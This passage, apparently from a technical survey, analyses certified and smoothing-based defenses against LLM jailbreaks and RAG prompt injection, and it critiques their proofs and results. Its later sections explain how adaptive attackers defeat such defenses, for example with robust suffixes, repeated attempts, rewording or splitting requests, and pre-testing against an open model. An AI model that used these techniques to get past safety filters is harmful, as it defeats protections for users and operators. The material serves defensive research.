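All of these certificates protect a label. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends smoothing to the written answers of models that take images as well as text. An oracle, acting as a judge, sorts the answers into categories, and smoothing certifies the category. The guarantee requires a known limit on how often the oracle is wrong. Seferis and colleagues also find that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual reduces the radius only slightly, which is consistent with the early plateau in the masking example.

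A jailbreak certificate of this kind depends on the model as well as the judge. The proof limits how many votes an attack can change, but the certificate holds only if the original margin is too large for those changes to overturn. That margin depends on how well the model recognizes a harmful request from fragments, and doing this well usually takes extra training.

### Masking a chat prompt

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* applies masking to a chat model in a method called Certified Semantic Smoothing (CSS). Each copy keeps all of the developer's instructions and the chat template, plus k randomly chosen user tokens. CSS hides the other tokens by blocking the model's attention to them rather than inserting a mask symbol, so the visible tokens keep their original positions. The attacker knows everything about the model and can change up to R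 of the user's tokens, but not the template. CSS certifies the majority label, which is either refusal or compliance.

Models are not normally trained on prompts with missing tokens, so CSS fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on prompts with random tokens hidden, using the correct safety label as the target. The training set is 80% of AdvBench. CSS's designers call the remaining 20% an out-of-distribution test, although AdvBench contains many near-duplicates.

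With 70% of the tokens kept, CSS reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. With CSS, TAP and AutoDAN, two attacks that write more fluent prompts, succeeded 0.8% and 1.5% of the time. The paper reports certified accuracy of 89.4% on the GCG prompts and an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens, based on 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence.

These radii can't be right, because by the masking argument a method that keeps 70% of the tokens can't certify one replacement. The paper's proof is consistent with this. It shows that the leading label wins if its lead exceeds 2Δ, with n in Δ now counting only the user's tokens. But the theorem and the algorithm give a threshold that works out to 2Δ − 1. With two labels, the leading label's vote share p must exceed Δ + 1/2, but the printed threshold only requires p > Δ. At 70% retention with one changed token, Δ is 0.7, so the printed rule would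 certify a vote of 75%.

The paper shows that its bound is tight with the example of a model that misbehaves whenever it sees a certain trigger token. An attacker who inserts that trigger once would put it in 70% of the copies and win the vote, even if the model had refused every copy before.

| User tokens kept | Reported median radius | Most the proof allows | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
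| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. With a valid certificate for six tokens, the model would score only nine points above that.

The misprint doesn't explain all the discrepancies. At 70% retention, even the printed rule certifies at most 7 changed tokens when all 100,000 copies agree, so the median of 8 and average of 14.6 must come from some other calculation. The two tables also disagree on ordinary accuracy at this setting (94.1% and 67.9%), although the paper names MMLU as its measure. The drop in GCG's success rate may well be real, since hiding tokens breaks a fragile suffix and the training helps, but it is evidence only for an empirical defense.

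### Certifying a suffix as a set of replacements

The CSS threat model includes insertions and deletions, but its proof compares texts position by position, so the proof covers only replacements. Inserting one word near the start would shift everything after it, which would count as a change to nearly every token.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) handles suffixes by padding. Its method, DCRS, adds dummy tokens after the request, so a suffix of the same length amounts to replacing the dummies. The threat model is then any suffix up to a length fixed in advance. Padding alone doesn't remove the limits of masking. For a 16-token request with 4 tokens visible in each copy, a vote over random subsets can certify a suffix of at most two tokens.

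DCRS combines the random subsets with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens. The masking proof treats a copy as lost if it contains any changed token, however close the new token is to the old one. With noise, part of that copy's vote still counts.

A simple version of the argument shows how much this could help, although the bound in DCRS may be tighter. If the changed tokens together move the embeddings by a distance D, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the vote shifts by at most

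Δ · ( 2Φ(D/2σ) − 1 ).

In the 40-token example, three changed tokens with D equal to σ shift the vote by 0.106 instead of 0.277, so a vote share of about 0.61 is enough. If D is 4σ, the shift is 0.264 and the noise provides almost no benefit. A jailbreaker chooses the tokens and doesn't need to keep changes small, so D can be as large as the vocabulary allows. The finer certificate is therefore most useful against small changes in wording.

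*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more realistic idea of what such certificates achieve. Its defense, DiffTextPure, randomly corrupts the prompt, uses a language model to clean it up and passes the result to the protected model. The analysis finds the worst case for any kind of random corruption by solving knapsack problems, much as in AdaptDel. When each corrupted token is replaced with a random one from the vocabulary, the certificate covers, on average, any attack that changes up to 2.02 tokens or adds a suffix of up to 6.41 tokens. Both lengths are well below the 20 tokens of a standard GCG suffix.

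### A guarantee for one prompt at a time

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (May 2026) certifies no set of attacks, despite its title. Its method, DR-Smoothing, randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with an operation such as spell-checking, translation, summary or paraphrase. The model answers each repaired copy, and a judge labels each answer. If at least half are refusals, the user gets one of them. Otherwise the model answers the original prompt.

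The theorem concerns the chance α that a single copy of one attacked prompt leads to a refusal. With N copies, the defense succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N ).

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, the theorem requires α to be at least 0.89. The paper calls this bound tight, but the exact binomial sum from the SmoothLLM analysis needs an α of only about 0.70. The paper also tests two copies, but the theorem gives no guarantee there because it would require an impossible α of 1.37.

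The larger gap is that the method neither measures α nor limits how far an attacker can lower it. The paper instead assumes that α rises with the disruption rate q at a slope of at least L, which it calls a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change and doesn't ensure that it rises. The argument needs a minimum rate at which disruption breaks the attack, and that rate, like k for SmoothLLM, depends on an attack the operator hasn't seen.

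DR-Smoothing with ten copies performed well in tests on AdvBench requests against GPT-3.5 and three open models of about 7 billion parameters each. These are its results when a small trained network chooses the repair operation.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95.2% → 0% | 98% → 20% | 80% → 38% | 38.1% → 36.7% |
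| Llama 2 | 49.4% → 0% | 12% → 2% | 31% → 1% | 36.6% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.4% → 1.0% | 32% → 10% | 60% → 38% | 61.6% → 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 56% → 12% | 64% → 31% | 63.2% → 61.2% |

SmoothLLM cut the instruction-following score to 19.8% on Vicuna and 31.3% on Qwen2.5, so repairing the copies recovers most of the score lost to damage. The repair also helps against GCG. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate was 7.2% with damage alone and zero with the repair added. AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies in fluent text, still worked on more than 30% of requests to three of the four models. PAIR succeeded slightly more often when it attacked the defended model directly.

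### Embedding noise without a certificate

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) presents RESTA, a defense for which it does not claim a proof. RESTA makes ten copies of the prompt and adds noise to the embeddings of the user's text in each. For each of the first 20 tokens of the answer, the model predicts a next token from every copy, and the most common prediction is added to all of them. The model then continues the answer from the prompt without noise. This design relies on the fact that a model usually continues an answer as it began, which GCG also exploits. RESTA needs no judge because the vote is on tokens.

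Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on attack prompts from JailbreakBench, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. On Vicuna-13B, GCG succeeded on 94% of requests without a defense, 7% with SmoothLLM and 9% with RESTA at its lower noise setting. RESTA preserved the quality of ordinary answers better than SmoothLLM. On AlpacaEval, where a model compares answers with those of a reference system, undefended Vicuna scored 61.5%, SmoothLLM 27.8% and RESTA 57.7%. RESTA reduced scores more on tests of following exact instructions, from 47% to 31.4%. PAIR still succeeded on 50% of requests at a mild noise level and 30.4% at a stronger one, and random-search suffixes succeeded on 44%.

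If RESTA's noise is the same in every direction, Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to each vote on a token, but ten copies are too few to certify a useful radius. RESTA takes no votes after the first 20 tokens, so the rest of the answer can't be certified this way.

The noise that worked best against PAIR rules out a certificate. To preserve each token's meaning, it only stretches or shrinks the embedding along its own direction. All noisy copies of a token therefore lie on one line through the origin, while copies of a token with a different direction lie on another. The two sets of copies don't overlap, so the votes on the original prompt give no information about the votes on the altered prompt, however many copies the operator draws.

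## Which attacks a certificate covers and which it leaves out

Each guarantee covers a set of texts that rarely matches what people mean by a kind of attack. The example here is a harmful request of 16 tokens, the AdvBench average, which the filter or the model is assumed to recognize in its plain form. An attacker tries eight altered versions, the last of which is hidden in a web page that the model reads while helping someone else. The table shows which versions are covered by the proofs for erase-and-check with an erase length of 20, for SmoothLLM, and for a masking vote whose copies show 4 tokens each.

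| Version | Erase-and-check (d = 20) | SmoothLLM | Masking vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-token suffix | Yes: one cut leaves the request | Only if few character changes break the suffix | No: the attacker holds over half the tokens |
| 40-token suffix | No, but yes with d = 40 | Same condition | No: same reason |
| One word replaced | No: erasing can't bring the old word back | No: there is no suffix | Yes, if over 75% of copies get the right label |
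| Paraphrase | No: the original wording is gone | No: there is no suffix | No: too many words differ |
| Role-play framing | Only in a two-block version, with at most 20 tokens per side | No: fluent text survives a few typos | No: the frame outweighs the request |
| Translation | No: the original wording is gone | No: there is no suffix | No: nearly every token differs |
| Split over three turns | No: no message holds the whole request | No: the formula covers one prompt | No: the proof covers one text |
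| Hidden in a web page | No: far more than 20 tokens surround it | No: there is no fragile suffix | No: the proof compares texts of equal length |

### Where the limits fall

Suffix length affects the defenses in the first two rows differently. Erase-and-check's certificate covers suffixes only up to the length d that the operator chooses, and raising d to 40 requires 20 more passes and causes some extra false alarms. SmoothLLM stops a longer suffix more easily, provided that the same number of character changes breaks it. Suppose a suffix fails once eight of its characters change, and SmoothLLM uses ten copies with 5% of characters swapped. Doubling the suffix from 96 to 192 characters raises the chance of stopping it from almost zero to more than 99.9%, because about nine altered characters land in each copy's suffix instead of fewer than five.

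Erase-and-check's certificate covers added text, whether gibberish or fluent, as long as the addition is short and the request is intact. It therefore covers a request followed by "for a detective novel I am writing", but not a request with a misspelled word. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

A masking vote covers a replaced word, as long as the word is a single token. Each masked copy of a 16-token request has a 25% chance of showing a given token, so replacing that token can shift the vote by at most 25 points. But one word can change what a request asks for, as in "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" and "Write a tutorial on how to make a cake." If a certificate proves that the first stays labeled harmful under any one-word replacement, it also proves that the second is labeled harmful. A smoothed filter that labels both correctly must therefore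 have a certified radius of zero on both, however good the underlying filter is.

Certificates can cover some role-play attacks, because a script often leaves the request intact and adds text before and after it. The version of erase-and-check for several inserted blocks covers this case if no block exceeds d tokens. With 20 added tokens on each side of a 16-token request, removing every possible pair of blocks takes about 267,000 filter passes. Since the added text is at the ends of the prompt, the operator could instead trim up to 20 tokens from each end, which takes 21 × 21 = 441 passes. The proof still works because one of the trimmed texts is the original request. Real scripts can be much longer, and 300 tokens on each side would require 90,601 passes. If the script rewords the request, as when a character explains the method in a story, trimming can't recover it.

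The false alarms would also be hard to accept. Kumar and colleagues tested the two-block version on 30 safe prompts with blocks of up to six tokens, and it was less accurate than the one-block version. With longer frames, erase-and-check also rejects more harmless prompts like the bomb-shelter question, which it rejects even with a perfect filter. For example, a moderator might paste in a user's post that asks for bomb instructions and write in front of it, "Which of our rules does this post break?" Erasing the question leaves only the post, which a good filter flags.

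A request split over three turns resembles the two-block case if the operator joins the user's messages before checking them. If the attacker has only cut a sentence into pieces with a little filler between them, removing the filler restores it. If the operator also includes the model's replies, the blocks between the pieces are usually far longer than 20 tokens. An attacker can instead ask three individually harmless questions and combine the answers, so that the harmful request appears nowhere in the conversation.

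Erase-and-check can still detect a paraphrased or translated harmful prompt with an adversarial suffix, but only if the filter recognizes the new wording without the suffix.

### A perfect score for a useless filter

A filter that labels every text harmful has a certified accuracy of 100%. It detects every harmful request, and by Theorem 1 erase-and-check keeps that detection rate for any erase length under all three threat models. A chatbot using this filter would refuse every request, including harmless ones. A masking vote has the same weakness, because a filter that always returns one label produces unanimous votes and therefore the largest radius the method allows.

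Image classifiers largely avoid this problem because their test sets contain every class, so a classifier that labels everything a dog is right only about the dogs. For prompts, certified accuracy usually counts only the harmful ones, so refusing harmless prompts doesn't lower it. Similarly, in *PRA-RAG*, a defense for systems that answer from retrieved documents, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that blanket refusals trivially lower the attack success rate, so they also require a minimum accuracy.

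Certified accuracy is informative only alongside the share of safe prompts that get through at the same setting. In suffix mode with Llama 2 and d = 20, erase-and-check has a certified accuracy of 92% and lets through 97% of safe prompts. A filter that flags everything has a certified accuracy of 100% but lets through no safe prompts.

The opposite failure is a harmful request that the filter misses even without an adversarial suffix. The Llama 2 filter misses 8% of AdvBench this way, and the certificate doesn't protect against those requests. The chatbot may still refuse them, but the certificate doesn't cover its refusals. The average miss rate on a test set also understates the problem, because attackers don't pick requests at random. If the filter catches 92 of 100 phrasings of a request, the attacker can use any of the other eight.

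A certificate can apply to a wrong label. Cullen, Liu and Montague (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, point out that certification can't by itself distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones, because adversarial examples can receive certificates too. If a masking vote labels a paraphrased harmful prompt safe by a wide margin, the proof guarantees that this wrong label will survive small changes. Erase-and-check doesn't have this flaw because it certifies only the label "harmful".

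A filter classifies text, but harm depends on who is asking and what they do with the answer. A toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question about a lethal dose, and a filter that sees only the question has to treat them alike, even if it made no errors on its test set. The certificate makes the filter's decision hard to change by adding tokens, but it can't make that decision right for both people.

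### Is a narrow certificate worth having?

The objection to certifying against insertions is that attackers will switch to another kind of attack. No proof in the table covers rewording a request, which can take thirty seconds, as in Zou and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5. If switching takes almost no effort, blocking insertions hardly lowers the risk.

*Position* (2025), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a broader version of this argument, mostly about classifiers. It grants that a certified defense rules out a whole family of attacks. But it argues that there is a gap between how secure such systems seem and how secure they are, which may give users who don't follow the technical details a false sense of security. It concludes that current guarantees may be more "security theater" than security. The gap is at least as wide for prompts. "Certified against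 adversarial prompts" sounds like protection from jailbreaks, but for erase-and-check it means that adding up to d tokens won't hide a request that the filter already catches.

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend narrow certificates for perturbations of bounded size, the usual threat model for images. They consider resistance to such perturbations necessary, but not sufficient, for using a model where security matters.

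This defense applies only partly to prompts. A filter that flags a request but accepts it with 20 junk tokens attached is defective, so resistance to junk is a fair minimal requirement. But a few added tokens can change what a request means, whereas a tiny change to the pixels doesn't change what a picture shows. The proofs therefore require more than resistance to junk, and they sometimes wrongly require a filter to give the same answer after the meaning has changed.

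For prompts, the certificate blocks a family of automated attacks that are easy to carry out. Finding a suffix takes computation, but anyone can paste one that already works on many requests. With erase-and-check in place, the operator doesn't have to test the defense again when a new optimizer appears. The proof also covers short fluent additions, which a perplexity filter would let through. This protection lasts as long as the theorem's conditions hold and the operator doesn't replace the filter with a worse one.

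The value of blocking adversarial suffixes depends on how easily an attacker can switch to another method. It would be high if the only alternative were writing jailbreaks by hand. But attacks such as PAIR and TAP automate rewording too, so blocking suffixes probably makes jailbreaking harder by less than the strength of the proof suggests. A certified filter therefore doesn't make a chatbot safe from jailbreaks, but it can still be useful as one layer among several because it lets the operator concentrate on rewordings.

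The objection is strong largely because a jailbreaker writes the whole prompt and can change it in any way. Someone who plants text in a web page has less freedom, because the user writes the question and other people write most of the pages. In that case, a limit on the attacker can describe the real situation instead of just making the proof easier.

### Certified answers from retrieved pages

Many chatbots and search engines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages from the web or a database and the model answers from them. An attacker who controls one passage can insert a false claim or an instruction, such as one to ignore the model's task. The harm is usually a wrong or hijacked answer to an innocent question, which may contain nothing for a safety filter to flag, so the useful guarantee is about the answer.

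*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defense with a certified guarantee against an attacker who knows the whole system and can put any text in a limited number of the retrieved passages, at any rank. The model answers the question separately from each passage, so a corrupted passage can affect only the answer drawn from it. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

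For example, suppose a system answers a multiple-choice question by taking one vote from each of ten retrieved passages, and the attacker controls one passage. If the nine clean passages give six votes for A and three for B, the attacker can raise B to four, and A still wins. If they split five to four, the attacker can force a tie, so the method can't certify the answer. In general, the winner's lead among the clean votes must be larger than the number of bad passages.

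Open questions are harder because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each passage's answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer from the keywords alone. If one of ten passages is bad and every passage produces an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers, so RobustRAG drops "Fuji" if it appears only in the attacker's answer. The attacker can still push a borderline keyword over the threshold, so the certification procedure tries every combination of borderline keywords and takes the worst answer. A second version combines the model's next-token probabilities instead, which works on longer answers.

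Xiang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Llama 2, on 100 questions from each dataset, with passages from Google Search. With one bad passage in ten, they certified correct answers on 69% to 71% of the multiple-choice questions. For short answers, they certified 31% to 38% on RealtimeQA, which covers recent events, and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions, which covers general topics. With five bad passages in ten, certified accuracy necessarily fell to zero.

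The defense was more accurate in practice than its certificate guarantees. When Xiang and colleagues planted an instruction in one of the ten passages, Mistral answered 5% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly without a defense and 72% with the keyword version, whose certified accuracy is 38%. Computing the certificate requires clean passages and a reference answer, so it gives an accuracy for a set of test questions but can't guarantee the answer to a live question. The certificate also covers only the step that writes the answer, and the guarantee no longer applies if an attacker fills most of the search results.

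Later methods are designed to lose less information when combining the answers, but they rely on more assumptions. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also answers from each document separately, then uses a language-inference model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, prefers higher-ranked documents in a tie, and generates the final answer from that set. If the contradiction detector never errs and fewer than half the documents are malicious, the set contains exactly the honest ones.

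With an imperfect detector, the proof requires that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and that the detector's error rates stay within limits. Under these conditions, the chance of selecting a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. But the limit on the rate of false contradictions also falls, from 6.25% with eight honest documents out of ten to 3.1% with sixteen out of twenty. The detector that Shen and colleagues chose scores 91.2% on a standard test and 70.2% on a deliberately hard one. These scores mix several kinds of error, so they don't show that the condition fails, but they give little reason to assume that it holds.

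PRA-RAG uses the counting argument behind the masking vote, with documents in place of tokens. Tan and colleagues form every subset of a given size and look for the smallest region of embedding space that contains more than half of them. With ten documents and subsets of three, one bad document leaves 84 of the 120 subsets clean, but two leave only 56, which is not a majority. The theorem limits how far the embedding of the combined text can move. A small movement could still change the answer, so the guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. Tan and colleagues designed the method more for false statements than for planted instructions. Their argument that the selected subset is clean assumes separability, although they say the method doesn't require clean and poisoned passages to be separable.

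Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, explicitly assume that honest and poisoned documents are separated. They run each document through a second model, measure how it shifts that model's internal state, and discard the documents that lie far from the majority. They prove that the remaining context contains no poisoned document if honest documents are in the majority, agree closely enough with one another, and all lie at least a certain distance from every poisoned one. They acknowledge that some false documents may not meet this last condition. The distance depends on what the attacker writes, as does the number of changes that breaks a SmoothLLM suffix, and an operator can't measure the distance without knowing which documents are false.

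## Adaptive attacks: when the attacker knows the defense

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it. For SmoothLLM, that means knowing the perturbation rate, the number of copies and the judge, but not the random draws for the next prompt. Cryptographers have assumed that attackers know the design since Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for it in 1883, because a defense that relies on a secret design fails once the design leaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that a test shouldn't limit the attacker's computing budget either, because whether a defense works is a separate question from how much computing it takes to break.

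### What an informed attacker can overturn

An adaptive attack can overturn a measured success rate, because the rate reflects only the attacks that were tested. A correct proof holds against every attack within its threat model, including adaptive ones. For example, Theorem 1 for erase-and-check covers every suffix of up to d tokens, even if the attacker has the filter's code and weights.

SmoothLLM's guarantee is easier to get around because it depends on k, the number of character changes needed to break the suffix, and the attacker chooses the suffix. An attacker who finds a suffix with a high k can jailbreak the model without contradicting the theorem. The probabilistic version has the same weakness, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that an attacker could in theory optimize against a surrogate, a stand-in for the defense that an optimizer can handle.

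Certificates computed from measured votes, if their threshold is right, hold against an informed attacker who stays within the certified radius.

### Suffixes aimed at the bare filter

RandEC, GreedyEC and GradEC are faster versions of erase-and-check that lack its certificate, so their detection rates depend on the attacks used to test them. Kumar and colleagues optimized their suffixes against the DistilBERT filter alone, without requiring that a suffix still fool the filter after some of its tokens were erased.

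The omission matters most for GreedyEC, which deletes one token per round. After nine rounds, every text it has checked still contains at least 11 tokens of a 20-token suffix, so it has never checked the clean request. Its detection rate is over 94% because GCG suffixes tend to fail when they lose a few tokens, and an attacker could search for suffixes that still work after losing them.

RandEC checks the clean request in 30% of calls at the tested setting, but the published test doesn't show whether an attacker could find a suffix that fools the DistilBERT filter on all the other shortened versions of the prompt.

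### Does a missing gradient stop GCG?

In an appendix on whether anyone can jailbreak SmoothLLM, Robey and colleagues state a proposition that GCG cannot attack it adaptively because SmoothLLM is not differentiable. Its random changes to the prompt, its vote and its random choice of answer have no gradient for GCG to follow.

The premise is true, but the same argument would imply that GCG can't break an undefended model either. Whether an answer counts as a jailbreak is a yes-or-no verdict, which also has no gradient. GCG instead optimizes the probability of a compliant opening, and it does break undefended models. Robey and colleagues describe this substitution just before the proposition. To show that GCG can't work against SmoothLLM, they would have to rule out every useful substitute objective there too.

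Research on image classifiers had already shown that a defense can fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Athalye and colleagues broke several defenses, some of which contained a step with no gradient. For those, they used a smooth approximation of the step when computing gradients. Tramèr and colleagues later broke defenses whose designers had run adaptive tests.

Text is harder to optimize than pixels, which gives the SmoothLLM argument some practical support. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. But this means only that gradient search is difficult, and a defender needs some reason to think that other kinds of search will fail too.

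Later papers have repeated the argument. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* states that only black-box attacks, which need no access to the model's internals, can adapt to a defense that has no gradients. It therefore includes no adaptive GCG test. The zeros it reports against GCG come from suffixes optimized against undefended models.

### The surrogate test

Besides the proposition, Robey and colleagues looked for a surrogate that GCG could attack. Their first idea was to average GCG's loss over many altered copies of the prompt, but changing characters changes how the text splits into tokens, so the copies have different lengths and their gradients don't line up. They avoided this by altering tokens instead of characters. Their surrogate averages the loss over N copies of the suffix, each with a share q of its tokens changed at random, so a suffix scores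 well only if it tends to still work after these changes.

They then tested the resulting suffixes on the real SmoothLLM with ten copies and several perturbation rates. The attacks were no stronger than ordinary GCG attacks, and Robey reports the same result in his dissertation. The test is better evidence than the proposition, but it has several limits.

The surrogate's damage is much milder than SmoothLLM's at the same q. The Llama 2 suffixes average 96 characters, or about five per token if they have the standard 20 tokens. At q = 10%, the surrogate changes two of the 20 tokens, while SmoothLLM changes about ten of the 96 characters, which fall in about eight different tokens. Optimizing against damage to two tokens selects only weakly for suffixes that survive damage to eight. SmoothLLM also damages the request, which the surrogate leaves intact.

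The result is also hard to interpret. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on an ordinary suffix, so a tie means that the search found nothing better, perhaps because sturdier suffixes don't exist or because the search was poor. Knowing how often the new suffixes worked on the surrogate would help, but the published chart shows only how often they worked on SmoothLLM.

Robey and colleagues also argue that most of the computation falls on the attacker. Generating one GCG suffix takes about 90 minutes on an A100, a data-center GPU, while SmoothLLM answers a prompt in about four seconds. Averaging over ten copies would raise the attacker's time to roughly 15 hours on one GPU. Nasr and colleagues would not count that as security, since they exclude any defense that a GPU cluster can beat in a day. The attacker also has to do this computation only once for a suffix that works on many requests.

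### PAIR against defended models

PAIR needs no gradient, only the target's answers, so an attacker can run it against any defended chatbot. The DR-Smoothing paper uses it to test both its own method and competing defenses. The table gives PAIR's success rate on each model, first with prompts made for the undefended model and then with PAIR run directly against the defended one. The DR-Smoothing row is for the version in which a trained network chooses the repairs.

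| Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Perplexity filter | 96% → 98% | 12% → 12% | 32% → 32% | 42% → 46% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% → 12% | 2% → 2% | 6% → 6% | 8% → 10% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% → 60% | 6% → 8% | 24% → 28% | 34% → 40% |
| DR-Smoothing | 20% → 22% | 2% → 2% | 10% → 12% | 12% → 16% |

The adaptive attack succeeded against SmoothLLM more often than the ordinary one on all four models, but the increases were small. Every PAIR figure in the paper is an even percentage, which suggests 50 requests per test. If so, the rise from 52% to 60% on Vicuna is four requests. On GPT-3.5, a competing defense that paraphrases the prompt let through slightly fewer adaptive attacks than ordinary ones (22% against 24%). An attacker who knows more shouldn't do worse, so differences of this size may be noise.

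The rise in attack success against erase-and-check on Vicuna, from 6% to 12%, doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the theorem's threat model doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the request, as PAIR does. Erase-and-check kept these rates low, but it also lowered Vicuna's score on following ordinary instructions from 38.1% to 19.3%.

This is a mild adaptation because it mainly involves running an existing attack against the defended model, and PAIR already adjusts to the answers it gets. An attacker who redesigned the attack around the vote, or used far more queries, might do better.

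### Twelve defenses broken in 2025

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, ran a much heavier test on twelve published defenses. They used four kinds of attack:

- gradient-based search;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks;
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes changes to promising prompts;
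- an online competition with over 500 human participants.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks weren't just exploiting flaws in the scoring. Some of the defenses target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text the model reads.

| Kind of defense | Defenses | Success of the automated attacks |
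|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for both |
| Protective instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for all three |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
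| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |

Many of these defenses had looked nearly perfect. Attack success rates were as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching against a fixed set of attacks, and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The figures aren't comparable across defenses because Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's own test procedure.

The twelve defenses don't include SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, or any other smoothing defense, so the study doesn't measure how well smoothing holds up. But its results are a reason to give less weight to the designers' own tests, including the surrogate test. Data Sentinel's designers trained their detector to withstand adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none, yet Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time.

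The results also weaken the argument that a defense is safe because attackers lack gradients. Against RPO, which adds an optimized protective instruction to the prompt, reinforcement learning reached a 98% success rate and the gradient attack 96%. The human participants had no gradients and often only limited feedback. On a selected subset of the tests, they collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%.

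The filter results are the most relevant to erase-and-check. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are fine-tuned BERT-family classifiers, much like erase-and-check's DistilBERT filter, and the search attack used their confidence scores as feedback. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary workplace notes. Erasing tokens from such a note would leave nothing for the filter to flag, so erase-and-check wouldn't help.

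MELON is the closest of the twelve defenses to smoothing because it also runs the model more than once. It runs the model normally, then again with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize. If both runs make the same tool call, such as sending an email, MELON treats the call as coming from planted text. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. But an attack on MELON has to make the two runs behave differently, while an attack on SmoothLLM has to succeed on most of the copies. The second task may be harder, so the 95% figure can't be applied to SmoothLLM.

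### Trying the same prompt again

Nasr and colleagues explain the 76% partly by chance. The search tried enough candidates to find some that happened to act only in the first run. Repetition helps even more against a defense that makes random choices, because an attacker can send the same prompt again and get new draws. If the defense holds with probability h on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails at least once in n attempts is

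1 − hⁿ.

For h = 99% and 500 attempts, this is about 99.3%.

| Holds per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99.4% | above 99.99% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.998% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |

The 95% in the top row is the target in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, and the bottom row is what their assumptions imply for ten copies. Their threat model doesn't limit the number of calls to SmoothLLM, and an organization that barely met the 95% target would probably be jailbroken within 14 attempts.

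The calculation applies to the defense success probability, which describes one prompt and the defense's own randomness. It doesn't apply directly to an attack success rate of 1%, which is an average over many requests. Like the averages behind ε, that rate could come from one request in a hundred that always gets through, in which case repetition would gain the attacker nothing. A few trials per prompt do little to show whether the other prompts sometimes get through, because the defense would block all five trials for 95% of prompts that get through 1% of the time.

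When an adversarial suffix is fragile, SmoothLLM can increase the number of attempts an attacker needs much faster than it increases the defender's work. Suppose each altered copy has a 7% chance of being jailbroken, and an attempt succeeds only if more than half the copies are. With ten copies, about one attempt in 52,000 succeeds, and with twenty, about one in 55 million. Doubling the number of copies therefore multiplies the average number of attempts needed by about a thousand.

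That advantage disappears with a sturdier suffix. If 40% of copies are jailbroken, an attempt succeeds 17% of the time with ten copies and 13% with twenty. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 84% with ten copies and 74% with twenty. The attacker gains much more from improving the suffix than from resending it. If the chatbot runs on an open model, the attacker can run the same model and defense privately, and send only a suffix that has already won most of its votes there.

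Erase-and-check with the DistilBERT filter gives the same result every time, so resending a prompt doesn't help the attacker. The Llama 2 filter's results vary from run to run, so Theorem 1 guarantees only a probability of detection per attempt. If the filter's 8% miss rate means that each request has an 8% chance of going undetected, an attacker could have up to a 98% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts under Theorem 1. RandEC could do much worse. If only the exact cut exposes a suffix, an attacker would have a 91% chance of succeeding within two attempts.

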